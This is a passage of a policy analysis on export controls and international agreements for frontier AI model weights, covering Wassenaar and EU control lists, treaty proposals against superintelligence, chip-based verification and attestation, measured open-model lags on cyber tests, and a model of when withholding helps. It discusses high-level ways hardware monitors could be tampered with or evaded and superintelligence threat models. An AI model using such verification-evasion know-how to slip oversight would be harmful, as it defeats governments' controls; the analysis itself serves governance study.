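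The exemption for vulnerability disclosure covers only communication with the people responsible for fixing a flaw or coordinating its repair. It does not clearly cover two researchers who privately compare notes on an exploit with no plan to report it.

This entry is also the closest the list comes to controlling a dangerous model. A company that fine-tuned a model to write exploits, and sold the weights for that purpose, would probably be selling software "specially modified" to generate intrusion software. The case for applying the entry to Claude Mythos 5 would be much weaker because Anthropic built it as a general-purpose model, even though it could do the same work.

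An entry on weights could replace the test of purpose with a test of ability, but the result would depend heavily on how officials measured ability. In July 2026 the British and American AI testing institutes gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a set of 41 recent browser flaws to exploit. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. A threshold of ten would separate Kimi K3 from those models, but the testers had turned off the closed models' system-level safeguards. A developer also learns a model's score only after training it, whereas it can know the training compute beforehand, and later fine-tuning could move a model across the threshold.

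Whatever the threshold, the exemptions would need to be written as carefully as the control entry. They would need to cover sending weights to testers, such as a government institute or an outside security firm, which is the equivalent of reporting a software bug. Multinational developers would also need to share files among their own offices. Wassenaar took four years to add comparable exemptions to an existing control, and every member had to agree to them.

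### Quantum computers, chips and the way round a veto

From 2022 members discussed new entries on quantum computers, advanced chips and some kinds of 3D printing. They could not reach consensus, so governments that wanted the controls began to adopt them separately. By late 2023 the Netherlands and Spain had published national lists covering chipmaking or quantum items, according to VATupdate's *Trade controls the European Commission publishes a summary of national control lists* (2023). Britain followed in April 2024, Canada in July, and Japan and the United States in September. The American rule let exporters send the new items without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls.

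The national texts matched because the same experts had already argued over them in Vienna. The British, Canadian and American quantum entries all start at 34 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In the EU version, a machine with 34 to 99 qubits needs a licence only if its error rate for a basic operation is at most one in 10,000. This error threshold rises in steps with the number of qubits, and from 2,000 qubits the entry covers any machine, whatever its error rate.

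A weights entry could combine training compute with test scores, as the quantum entry combines qubits with error rates, and so cover the efficiently trained models that 4E091 left out. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would then need a licence only if it scored very highly, while one above 10^27 might need a licence whatever it scored. Such an entry would be more complex and would bring some of the uncertainty that a threshold based on compute alone avoids.

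The EU needed a legal mechanism to join in as a bloc because the Commission may update Annex I only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted through the regimes or treaties. A Russian veto in Vienna therefore also blocked additions to the EU list. In January 2024 the Commission proposed that member states could accept matching commitments themselves. On 23 May 2025 all the member states told the Commission they had done so, and it added the blocked items that autumn. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) describes this as sidestepping Moscow's veto. The member states accepted a second batch of commitments in April 2026.

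The second batch shows how detailed such an entry can become. The first batch controlled chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more. The second added data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, but only if their TPP divided by the relevant chip area in square millimetres is at least 5.92. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 600 square millimetres scores 6.7 and needs a licence, while one with the same TPP and an area of 800 square millimetres scores 5 and does not.

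A similar agreement on weights would not need Russia's or China's consent. It would matter even in countries that train no frontier models, because they host copies. For example, Larch, the invented American model, is on a rented server in Norway. If the Norwegian operator sends the file to Brazil and only an American control is in force, Washington has to pursue the operator. With a matching Norwegian control, Norway's officials could inspect and prosecute the operator. Norway already copies the EU list into its own regulations (Mondaq, *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation*, 2026), so one EU decision would cover Norway too.

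An EU entry would also treat all member states alike, unlike the American rule of January 2025. It would automatically ban sales of the listed item to Russia as well, because EU sanctions prohibit selling anything in Annex I there.

The quantum and chip controls spread because the United States wanted them and adopted them itself. It has not done the same for model weights, and it deleted its control on them, 4E091, the day before the newest EU list took effect. Since most closed frontier weights are American, allies that listed weights now would be controlling onward transfers of files that the United States lets its own companies send abroad without a listing.

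The Australia Group may be another venue for controlling models with dangerous biological abilities. It recently tightened its control on machines that build DNA, lowering the threshold from chains of 1,500 bases to 500. Russia belongs to the other three regimes but not to this one, so it could not veto a narrow entry on models built to design pathogens, though every member would still have to agree.

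### How quickly could an entry change?

The ordinary route takes about two years from proposal to law. If Wassenaar members proposed an entry in early 2027, they could adopt it that December at the earliest, and the EU would then need most of another year to add it to its own list. The EU removed underwater cameras and lights from that list on 20 November 2026, almost twelve months after Wassenaar had dropped them. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts six updates to the EU list in a little over four years.

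Bypassing Wassenaar saved some of that time. The first batch of EU-only entries took effect just under six months after the states committed to them, and the second took effect after seven. Part of the delay comes from the objection period, since the European Parliament and the Council each have two months to object and can extend that by two more.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 five months after Fable 5, so a control-list entry that named particular models, as the June letter did, would be out of date before it took effect. A fixed compute threshold would last longer, but officials would have to raise it as open models improved or keep restricting weights with freely available equivalents. A moving threshold like the one in Note 2 of 4E091 would avoid this. But if thirty governments used one, they would all have to calculate the reference figure in the same way, or the same model could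 need an export licence in Japan but not in France.

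## Which new international instruments have been proposed?

Existing regimes change their control lists slowly, and any member can block an addition. Researchers and a few governments have therefore proposed new arrangements for advanced AI. Under the mildest proposal, the United States would promise its allies not to cut off their access to American models without warning. The most severe is a treaty that would ban every training run larger than a hundredth of the threshold in the US rule of January 2025.

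Five designs cover most of this range. Some exist as full drafts and others only as outlines.

| Design | What it restricts | Who joins | How members check compliance | What non-members get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier group | Exports of listed weights | States that train frontier models, and perhaps states that host copies | National licensing and shared records of refusals | A licence decision for each sale |
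| Chips in return for regulation | Sales of advanced chips | Any state with approved rules for its own developers | An international agency certifies each state's rules | No advanced chips |
| Treaty against superintelligence | Training, research and chips | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Inspectors in data centres, and intelligence services | No AI chips; sanctions or force if they start a banned project |
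| Guaranteed access | A government's freedom to cut off foreign users | Producer states and their allies | Consultation, and remedies after a breach | Whatever the producer allows |
| Secured hosting | The places where weights may run | Approved data-centre operators and their governments | Audits now, checks built into chips later | Remote access at most |

### A supplier group for models

A supplier group for frontier models would work much as Wassenaar does, with each government licensing its own exporters. Its members would probably need a common control-list entry for closed weights and common security conditions for copies stored abroad. They could also adopt the "no-undercut" rule of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, under which a government that refuses a sale tells the other members, and they consult it before approving a similar one. If the US government refused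 to license the transfer of a copy of Larch, the invented American model, to a company in Jakarta, the French government would have to consult it before approving a sale of Hazel, the French model, to the same company.

How quickly a new control group could start, and what it would cover, depends largely on whether China joins. The United States and its allies could start quickly because they have already adopted matching controls on quantum computers and chips, but their group would mainly cover closed weights, which American companies rarely sell. Including China would bring in the makers of the leading open models, but China would have to accept common limits on releases that its own draft rules would license automatically. Negotiators could start from the threshold of 10^26 operations that both the United States and China have used, though a control based on compute alone would at first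 restrict mostly American companies.

Governments have so far discussed only part of what a supplier group would need. Four days after the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, leaders at the G7 summit discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. The scheme would have let allied countries or companies use the most advanced American models. It covered who may receive a model, but a supplier group's members must also restrict their own exports.

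Allies may object that they would bear the costs of a policy made in Washington. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, accepts this and argues that the allied regime will not last unless the United States acknowledges the uneven costs and offsets them. Park's argument concerns AI export controls, which so far have mostly covered chips, where allied companies lose sales. Few allies have frontier weights to sell, so they would more likely ask for secure access to American models than for money.

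### Chips in return for regulation

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they can share in peaceful nuclear technology.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international agency that would certify whether a country regulates its frontier developers properly. Members of the agreement would sell advanced AI chips only to certified countries. A government that wanted to build data centres would therefore have to supervise the companies that used them, under outside scrutiny. The agreement would restrict weights only indirectly, through each country's certified rules for its developers.

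Belfield also proposes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would buy a leading cluster and train a frontier model together. Members could give users in every participating country access to one central model through an API, or send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would run the service locally. Belfield compares the second method to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations, so that each country gets electricity without its own enrichment plant.

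The comparison with reactor fuel is weakest on the point that matters most for transfers. Reactor fuel needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, and a power station uses it up. A frontier model's weights are ready to use, and a perfect copy could leak from a licensed agency with poor security while the agency kept its own.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose a narrower kind of non-proliferation. It aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track the material for nuclear weapons, protect model weights from theft, and have developers build in safeguards and check their customers. In a separate part of the strategy, they expect great powers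 to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any attempt at AI dominance.

Under this plan, the United States and China could keep training larger models, and non-members would lose nothing unless they helped a rogue actor. The obvious objection is that rivals will not cooperate. The plan's defense is that the great powers cooperated over nuclear weapons during the Cold War, because each was safer if terrorists and unstable states had none. This is a good argument for guarding chips and weights, which each government can do alone, but a weaker one for telling a rival where the chips are.

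### A treaty against superintelligence

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the number of nuclear states but did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, argue that a similar record would not be good enough for superintelligence, which they define as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think that nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe and that building even one could lead to human extinction.

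One draft agreement would put the United States and China in charge as the first members of an Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body would run the system from day to day. The rules on training would depend on the number of computing operations used.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | The developer reports its code and data; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve; only listed techniques allowed |
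| More than 10^24 | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 | Banned |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. The draft therefore requires owners to keep any larger group of chips in a declared facility under monitoring. Each state would have 120 days to register its chips and would update the register at least every 90 days.

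The articles on transfers deal with hardware. Anyone moving registered chips, even within one country, would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for the technical body's approval. The body would normally approve chip sales to members and reject sales to non-members. Transfers of chipmaking machines would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries and use models through an API, although the paper suggests that members could cut off both. By contrast, the US government's order of June 2026 stopped the use of a service without restricting any hardware.

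The draft also controls the spread of knowledge. Members could not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body had prohibited, including ways to train general-purpose models with much less computation. Controls on weights can miss an engineer who takes training methods to a foreign competitor, but this article would cover what she teaches there.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that banning research is "normally a bad idea", but they argue that the limits on training would not last without a ban. By the estimate they use, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a permitted run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 today. Eventually ordinary computers would be enough to train such a model, and governments would have to monitor those too.

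Verification is the draft's most developed part, but the authors acknowledge that its limit of 16 H100s will be hard to enforce. They think intelligence services could find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. The draft relies partly on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

Surprise inspections are the other weak point. Once the Executive Council approves one, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and each country must accept up to 20 a year. But the Council decides by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the draft expects both countries to use.

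Members could ultimately respond to a forbidden project, even in a country that never signed, with cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes. The draft presents force as a last resort and requires a public statement of its purpose and the conditions for stopping. These limits would not prevent a disputed intelligence report from starting a conflict, and the draft does not claim that they would.

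Critics also worry that tracking chips and researchers would strengthen authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because it might leave one to ten people in control of an obedient superintelligence. They concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign. They propose working toward the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

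In August 2025 they judged that existing models could not contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training and worry less about how models were used. That assumption is harder to defend now that AI does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. They also wrote that an agreement reached this late would have to control the running of models too, which requires more intrusive inspection and would bring remote access within the treaty.

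### Guaranteed access for allies

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that countries that will never train a frontier model negotiate standing assurances of access to foreign ones, as they already do for energy and defence supplies. Britain, for example, has committed £2 billion to expand its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, but that spending alone cannot secure continued access to American models. Under the proposal, a producer state would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its allies before doing so, exempt them where possible and provide a remedy if it broke its promise. The United States could include these assurances in the packages of chips, cloud services and models that it sells.

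Producer states would also set up priority access for allied cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and teams that respond to attacks. These users would keep access to a model even when the public lost it. Under this scheme, Anthropic could have kept serving a British electricity grid operator in June 2026 without checking the nationality of millions of users, because the operator would have been on a list. In its second letter that month, Commerce used the same method for American organisations.

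A breach would be easy to detect, since the service would stop. Enforcement would be harder, because a government that believes it faces an emergency may ignore its promise and argue about compensation afterwards. Allies would have some leverage. The paper cites the Dutch company ASML, the leading maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan's dominance in making chips. Allies would also face demands in return. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

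Woodward and Rogoyski argue that dependence on American models is a risk even if controls on models always leak, because a control can fail slowly and a country locked out for months during rapid progress suffers in the meantime. They also doubt that June 2026 was an aberration. They think governments tend to reuse an instrument once they have shown that it works, and they point to the growth of government reviews before release. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, two weeks after the order, supports this view, although OpenAI was responding to a request rather than an order.

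### Copies in secured data centres

Some customers need a model to run in their own country, because the law forbids them to send records abroad or because a distant server responds too slowly. A secured data centre there could run a copy of the model without giving it to the customer. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to arrange this by approving data centre operators. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, American companies and some allied ones could get a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere, while companies from most other countries could get one for specified locations. Neither kind covered countries under an arms embargo. The rule relied on auditors, guards and limits on network traffic.

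Newer proposals would add checks to the chips. Running Larch in Norway on ordinary hardware means decrypting its weights there, and a dishonest employee could then copy them. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that decrypts data only inside itself. The chip can also send a signed report of the software it is running, which is called attestation. Larch's developer could release the decryption key only after receiving a satisfactory report, and could withhold the key if the chip had moved to another country. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends hardware checks of this kind, under an international body with functions like the IAEA's.

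Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined 20 such mechanisms and rated how close each is to use. Billing records already show how much computing a customer rents. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise what they are doing. Meters built into chips would be harder to fool. In one design, a chip would carry 10,000 security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Together they would use fewer than 400 million transistors, which is less than half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

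No working prototype of such a meter exists. Ansari uses an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If companies began now, inspectors could rely on the meters some time between 2032 and 2034. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least mature. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful and think engineers could modify existing chips in one to two years if governments were already tracking those chips.

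A state that has physical possession of a chip can probably break its protections eventually. Ansari replies that the IAEA does not need perfect locks either, as long as inspectors can see that someone has tampered. That is persuasive for a meter that counts training operations, because a large training run takes months and other governments would have time to react. It is much less persuasive for stored weights, because the thief already has the file by the time an inspector finds the broken seal.

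### What governments have actually set up

Two international arrangements made in 2026 concern AI in general, and neither contains a rule on transfers. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the agreement says WAICO will promote cooperation and global governance and try to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that WAICO is outside the United Nations system. The members listed in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa, but none belongs to the G7 or the EU.

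President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places and spoke against stretching the idea of national security in AI, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). WAICO is therefore unlikely to adopt common export restrictions. It may still affect transfers through China's national rules, because the Ministry of Commerce has promised more help with certain AI exports among WAICO members. Its main effect on trade in models may be to give members easier access to Chinese technology.

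The other arrangement came from Xi's state visit to Washington in September. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". InfoCom pointed out that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share.

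Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda for the US-China AI dialogue on 10 November, before a summit in Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). None of this requires either government to license or refuse a transfer. The channel could help one government warn the other if someone stole the weights of a dangerous model, but only if both accepted that a theft counts as an incident.

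The talks also resemble the first stage of Scher and colleagues' plan, though President Trump has shown no interest in the later stages. After the September meeting, he said of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up," as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said that the United States would not slow its work.

### Licences to release a model at home

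A government can control transfers abroad without an export law by deciding which models companies may release at all. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of several AI proposals in Congress in December 2026, would require official approval before a company released an advanced model, according to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. If officials refused, nobody in the United States or abroad could use the model or download its weights. Such a law could therefore cover open publication, which American export rules mostly do not restrict. It would face the same free-speech challenge as an export licence for published weights, and it would not cover a model that a Chinese company published from China. Government review before release remains voluntary under the executive order of June 2026.

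### Verification and open weights

An inspector can confirm that a declared copy of a model is on a particular server, but not that no other copy exists. This is why Belfield, Scher and colleagues, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang all rely heavily on chips, which are physical objects that governments can count. A supplier group that controlled only weights would have no such substitute, so its members would have to trust one another's licensing offices and the security staff of private companies.

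Chip counts can provide reasonably good verification for a treaty that stops the training of very large models. They cannot do the same for a rule on which countries may hold a finished model, because a stolen model needs far fewer chips to run than it took to train.

Published weights are a problem for every proposal. Supplier-group licences and secured data centres would protect only the weights that developers keep private, unless members also agreed to restrict publication. Belfield's agreement would leave publication to each country's certified rules. Even the superintelligence treaty could not recall weights that are already public. By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and many had published the weights. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using these models and would limit only how much further training anyone may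 do.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting the publication of weights is a mistake because it pushes users towards unsupervised tools and deepens poorer countries' dependence on foreign providers. It proposes letting weights circulate and putting the safeguards in the hardware. That could work for the largest models, which need many advanced chips, but it would do little about smaller ones, which already run on ordinary computers without the proposed checks.

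Publishing model weights is an advantage for allies seeking guaranteed access. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store open weights and the chips to run them, in case a producer breaks its commitments.

### What each side would give up

| Design | The United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier group | Freedom to change its licensing rules alone | Discretion over its own licences, and possibly open release of its best models |
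| Chips in return for regulation | Chip sales to countries without approved rules | Independence in regulating its developers, in return for chips it is trying to make itself |
| Treaty against superintelligence | The chance to extend its lead, and much of its AI industry's business plan | The chance to catch up, and secrecy about its data centres |
| Guaranteed access | The power to cut off allies without notice | Little, while its leading models stay open |
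| Secured hosting | Little, since most of its leading models are already closed | Open release, if the rule covered its models |

The treaty would preserve the gap between the two countries, because American companies would keep their stronger existing models and Chinese companies could not train replacements for theirs. Beijing would have good reason to refuse unless Washington shared its models or accepted limits on using them. Washington would then have to give up a lead that Trump put at a year or more.

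Secured hosting and a supplier group built around closed weights would suit American companies' existing practice but require China to give up the open releases that have won its developers users around the world. China has little reason to accept either one without something in return, such as access to advanced chips. Belfield's agreement offers chip access, but Chinese factories already make AI chips, and the offer is worth less to Beijing as those factories improve.

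A guaranteed-access agreement would be the easiest of these proposals to start because the United States and one ally could sign it without China. It would protect that ally's hospitals and power companies from another sudden shutdown. It would not restrict any transfers, so it could accompany any of the other designs but not replace them.

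## Can controls on weights keep a capability from spreading?

A government that restricts transfers of model weights may want to deny a capability to others permanently, to delay its spread, or to decide who gets it first. Permanent denial fails as soon as anyone publishes an equivalent model. Delay is possible as long as an equivalent model takes time to appear. Deciding who gets the capability first is worthwhile only if those users finish something useful, such as repairing their software, before everyone else catches up.

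### How far open models trail closed ones

A foreign user who cannot get a closed model's weights can download an open model instead, so controls can delay the spread of a capability only until an open model has it. Analysts usually measure the lag between open and closed models by matching an open model to a closed one of equal capability and counting the time between their releases.

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing office, compares models using item response theory, a method from exam marking that estimates each model's ability together with each task's difficulty. On its scale, an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. In its May evaluation, CAISI (2026) scored the open Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

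The choice of tests can change the estimated gap between models by months. On the benchmarks DeepSeek published, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, included some that were not public, and found V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. High-school mathematics tests hardly separated the models, since both scored above 95 per cent. On an unpublished software test, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. For a similar reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one fixed set of benchmarks for models of every period.

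CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same method to a later Chinese model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested only cyberattack skills, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and also has a cyber version, which Barry used for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The newest comparison, from 3 December, is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

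| Measured by | Open model | Abilities tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | The best at each time | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General; cyber | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
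| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days at release |

AISI had measured a cyber gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so its figures suggest that the gap narrowed.

In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack on the 41 browser flaws, while the best closed models did so about half the time. The testers also used a simulated company network, where a full attack took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest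 closed models did so in six and seven of ten.

The single success matters because anyone can now download a model that sometimes breaks into a small, badly defended network unaided. But the simulation had no defenders and was built with a way in. The closed models also ran without their system-level safeguards. The testers could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 and estimated its overall cyber ability from the 41 flaws alone.

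Open models come closer to the best closed ones in other tests. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that GLM-5.2 found software flaws about as well as Anthropic's restricted Mythos. Finding a flaw is easier than building an attack from it, and on the benchmark of 41 flaws CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent and Mythos Preview at 57 per cent. The software around a model also affects its results. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent in the security firm Semgrep's test for one common flaw. Anthropic's coding agent scored 37 and 28 per cent in two set-ups, and Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53 to 61 per cent.

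### How much time a control can buy

Commerce restricted Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release. On 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index. Even if Commerce had kept the requirement in force, refused every application and prevented every leak, the control would have kept that level of general ability from foreigners for at most 145 days. After that, it would have withheld only Anthropic's particular version of that ability.

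Kimi K3.1 Pro also matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was only 64 days old. A control therefore gives little protection to a closed model released just before a strong open model, and more to one released just after. By 3 December, no open model had matched Claude Fable 5.2, which was released on 9 November.

A government can gain time by acting earlier. Raschka notes that developers may reach a score privately before they release anything, so a control that began when training ended would last longer than one that began at release. Each day officials spend drafting a rule shortens its protection by a day. Theft, copying, and foreign developers selling equivalent closed models also shorten that protection.

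Open models may take longer to match closed ones on a particular dangerous ability than on a general index. If an open model takes seven months to match a closed model's exploit skills, the control is useful for limiting that ability for seven months, even if the open model writes essays and ordinary code just as well after two.

Controls on chips may lengthen the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites reports that Z.ai postponed releases because it could rent fewer advanced chips, and suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The nine-month lag is a forecast, whereas Raschka's December figure for the leading Chinese model is about three months. Tighter rules on chip rentals would also take time to affect releases, because a laboratory may release a model it trained before the rules changed.

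China could lengthen the delay on its own, since most of the leading open models are Chinese. If Beijing withheld licences for new releases under its draft rules, American controls on closed weights would protect a lead for longer. But Washington cannot count on this, because the draft rules would license open releases automatically.

### When withholding does more good than harm

Delay is useful only if it affects the right people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem mathematically. A developer already has an AI model that can help both attackers and defenders. It can keep the AI model on its own servers, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with almost none. Government licences for closed weights would be closest to the first option.

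Commey divides users into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can seek a substitute through theft, distillation or other means. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include the many organisations and volunteers who maintain software. The main variables are listed below with Commey's example values, which are illustrations, not estimates.

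| Variable | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| λ_S | Rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute | 0.95 a year, an average wait of 13 months |
| λ_D | Rate at which defenders find one | 0.70 a year, an average wait of 17 months |
| q_S and q_D | How much the capability helps adversaries and defenders | 1.10 and 0.95 |
| m | Yearly harm by opportunists if the weights are public without safeguards | 0.62 |
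| δ and f | Share of that harm that safeguards prevent, and share of defensive value they cost | 0.62 and 0.13 |
| n and η | Share of defenders reached, and the extra protection from wide participation | n is 0.18 if hosted and 1 if public; η is 0.55 |
| b | Other yearly benefits, such as privacy and competition | 0.08 if hosted, 0.34 if public with safeguards |
| I | One-off cost of being unable to recall the weights | 0 if hosted, 0.38 if public with safeguards |
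| ρ | Discount rate, which gives later years less weight | 0.35 |

Under restriction, a group that finds substitutes at rate λ has the capability for a discounted time of λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)). With the example values, this is 2.09 for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, out of a maximum of 2.86. Adversaries have the capability for longer whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do, and restriction then widens the gap it was meant to protect against.

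This does not mean that the developer should publish. After one year, the chance that a group still has no substitute is e^(−λ), or 39 per cent for adversaries and 50 per cent for defenders. Multiplying that chance by how much the capability helps each group shows what publication would add, which is 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. This slightly favours defenders, but publication would also give opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other route in the model, nearly the whole capability at once.

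In the simplest version of the model, H is the harm that adversaries would do if they had the capability from the start, and L is the net loss from publishing if they had no other way to get it. Under restriction, adversaries still do a share of H, λ_S / (λ_S + ρ), because they eventually find a substitute. Withholding is better when that share is smaller than L / H.

Suppose H is 10, and publishing also causes 2 units of opportunistic misuse and permanent loss but brings 5 units of benefit, including better defence. L is then 10 + 2 − 5 = 7, so withholding is better if adversaries would do less than 70 per cent of the harm anyway. At a discount rate of 0.35, this is the case if they would wait more than about 15 months on average for a substitute. If the average wait is five months, they do 87 per cent of the harm and publishing is better. If opportunistic misuse and permanent loss came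 to 6 units instead of 2, L would be 11, which is more than H, so withholding would be better however quickly adversaries found a substitute.

When an open equivalent is a few months away, the case for withholding weights therefore rests mainly on stopping opportunists and preventing irreversible harm. Even that case is weaker than Commey's model implies, because the model assumes that each group finds a substitute independently and at a constant rate, whereas a public release of a rival's weights reaches all three groups on the same day. After such a release, a restriction harms defenders less than the model implies, but it no longer protects anyone from opportunists, who can download the rival's weights. Commey's model fits best before any open equivalent exists.

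Commey also assumes that a substitute is either adequate or useless, that the developer keeps to its announced policy, and that sophisticated adversaries can remove any safeguards from public weights. In 2,048 combinations of values, publishing with safeguards gave the best result in 43.6 per cent, giving defenders an early copy in 31.3 per cent, keeping the model hosted in 18.3 per cent, and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, and when Commey changed the range of values, the share for hosting varied from 7.7 to 32.3 per cent. The results show which facts a government would need. The most important is how long sophisticated adversaries take to find a substitute, which nobody has measured.

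### Theft, distillation and staff who move

Licences cover transfers that a company chooses to make, so they do little against theft, distillation or staff moving to competitors. These routes differ in how much they shorten the delay that controls impose. A thief has the current model at once, a developer that relies on distillation has to wait until it can query the original, and a researcher who changes employer helps only with the competitor's next model.

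In Commey's model, the rates at which separate routes produce a substitute add up. Suppose an open equivalent will arrive after five months on average, distillation would produce an adequate copy after a year on average, and theft would succeed once every five years on average. The yearly rates are 2.4, 1 and 0.2, which total 3.6, so the average wait is 12 / 3.6, or 3.3 months. Perfect security against theft would raise the wait to 3.5 months, a gain of about six days. With no open equivalent on the way, the same security would raise the wait from 10 months to 12. Protecting weights from theft is therefore much more valuable for an ability that open developers are not about to reach.

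Distillation may be part of the reason open models arrive so quickly, so the routes are not entirely separate. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot published Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were improperly distilling American models and raised the possibility of sanctions, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. If the accusations are right, better defences against distillation would also delay new open models.

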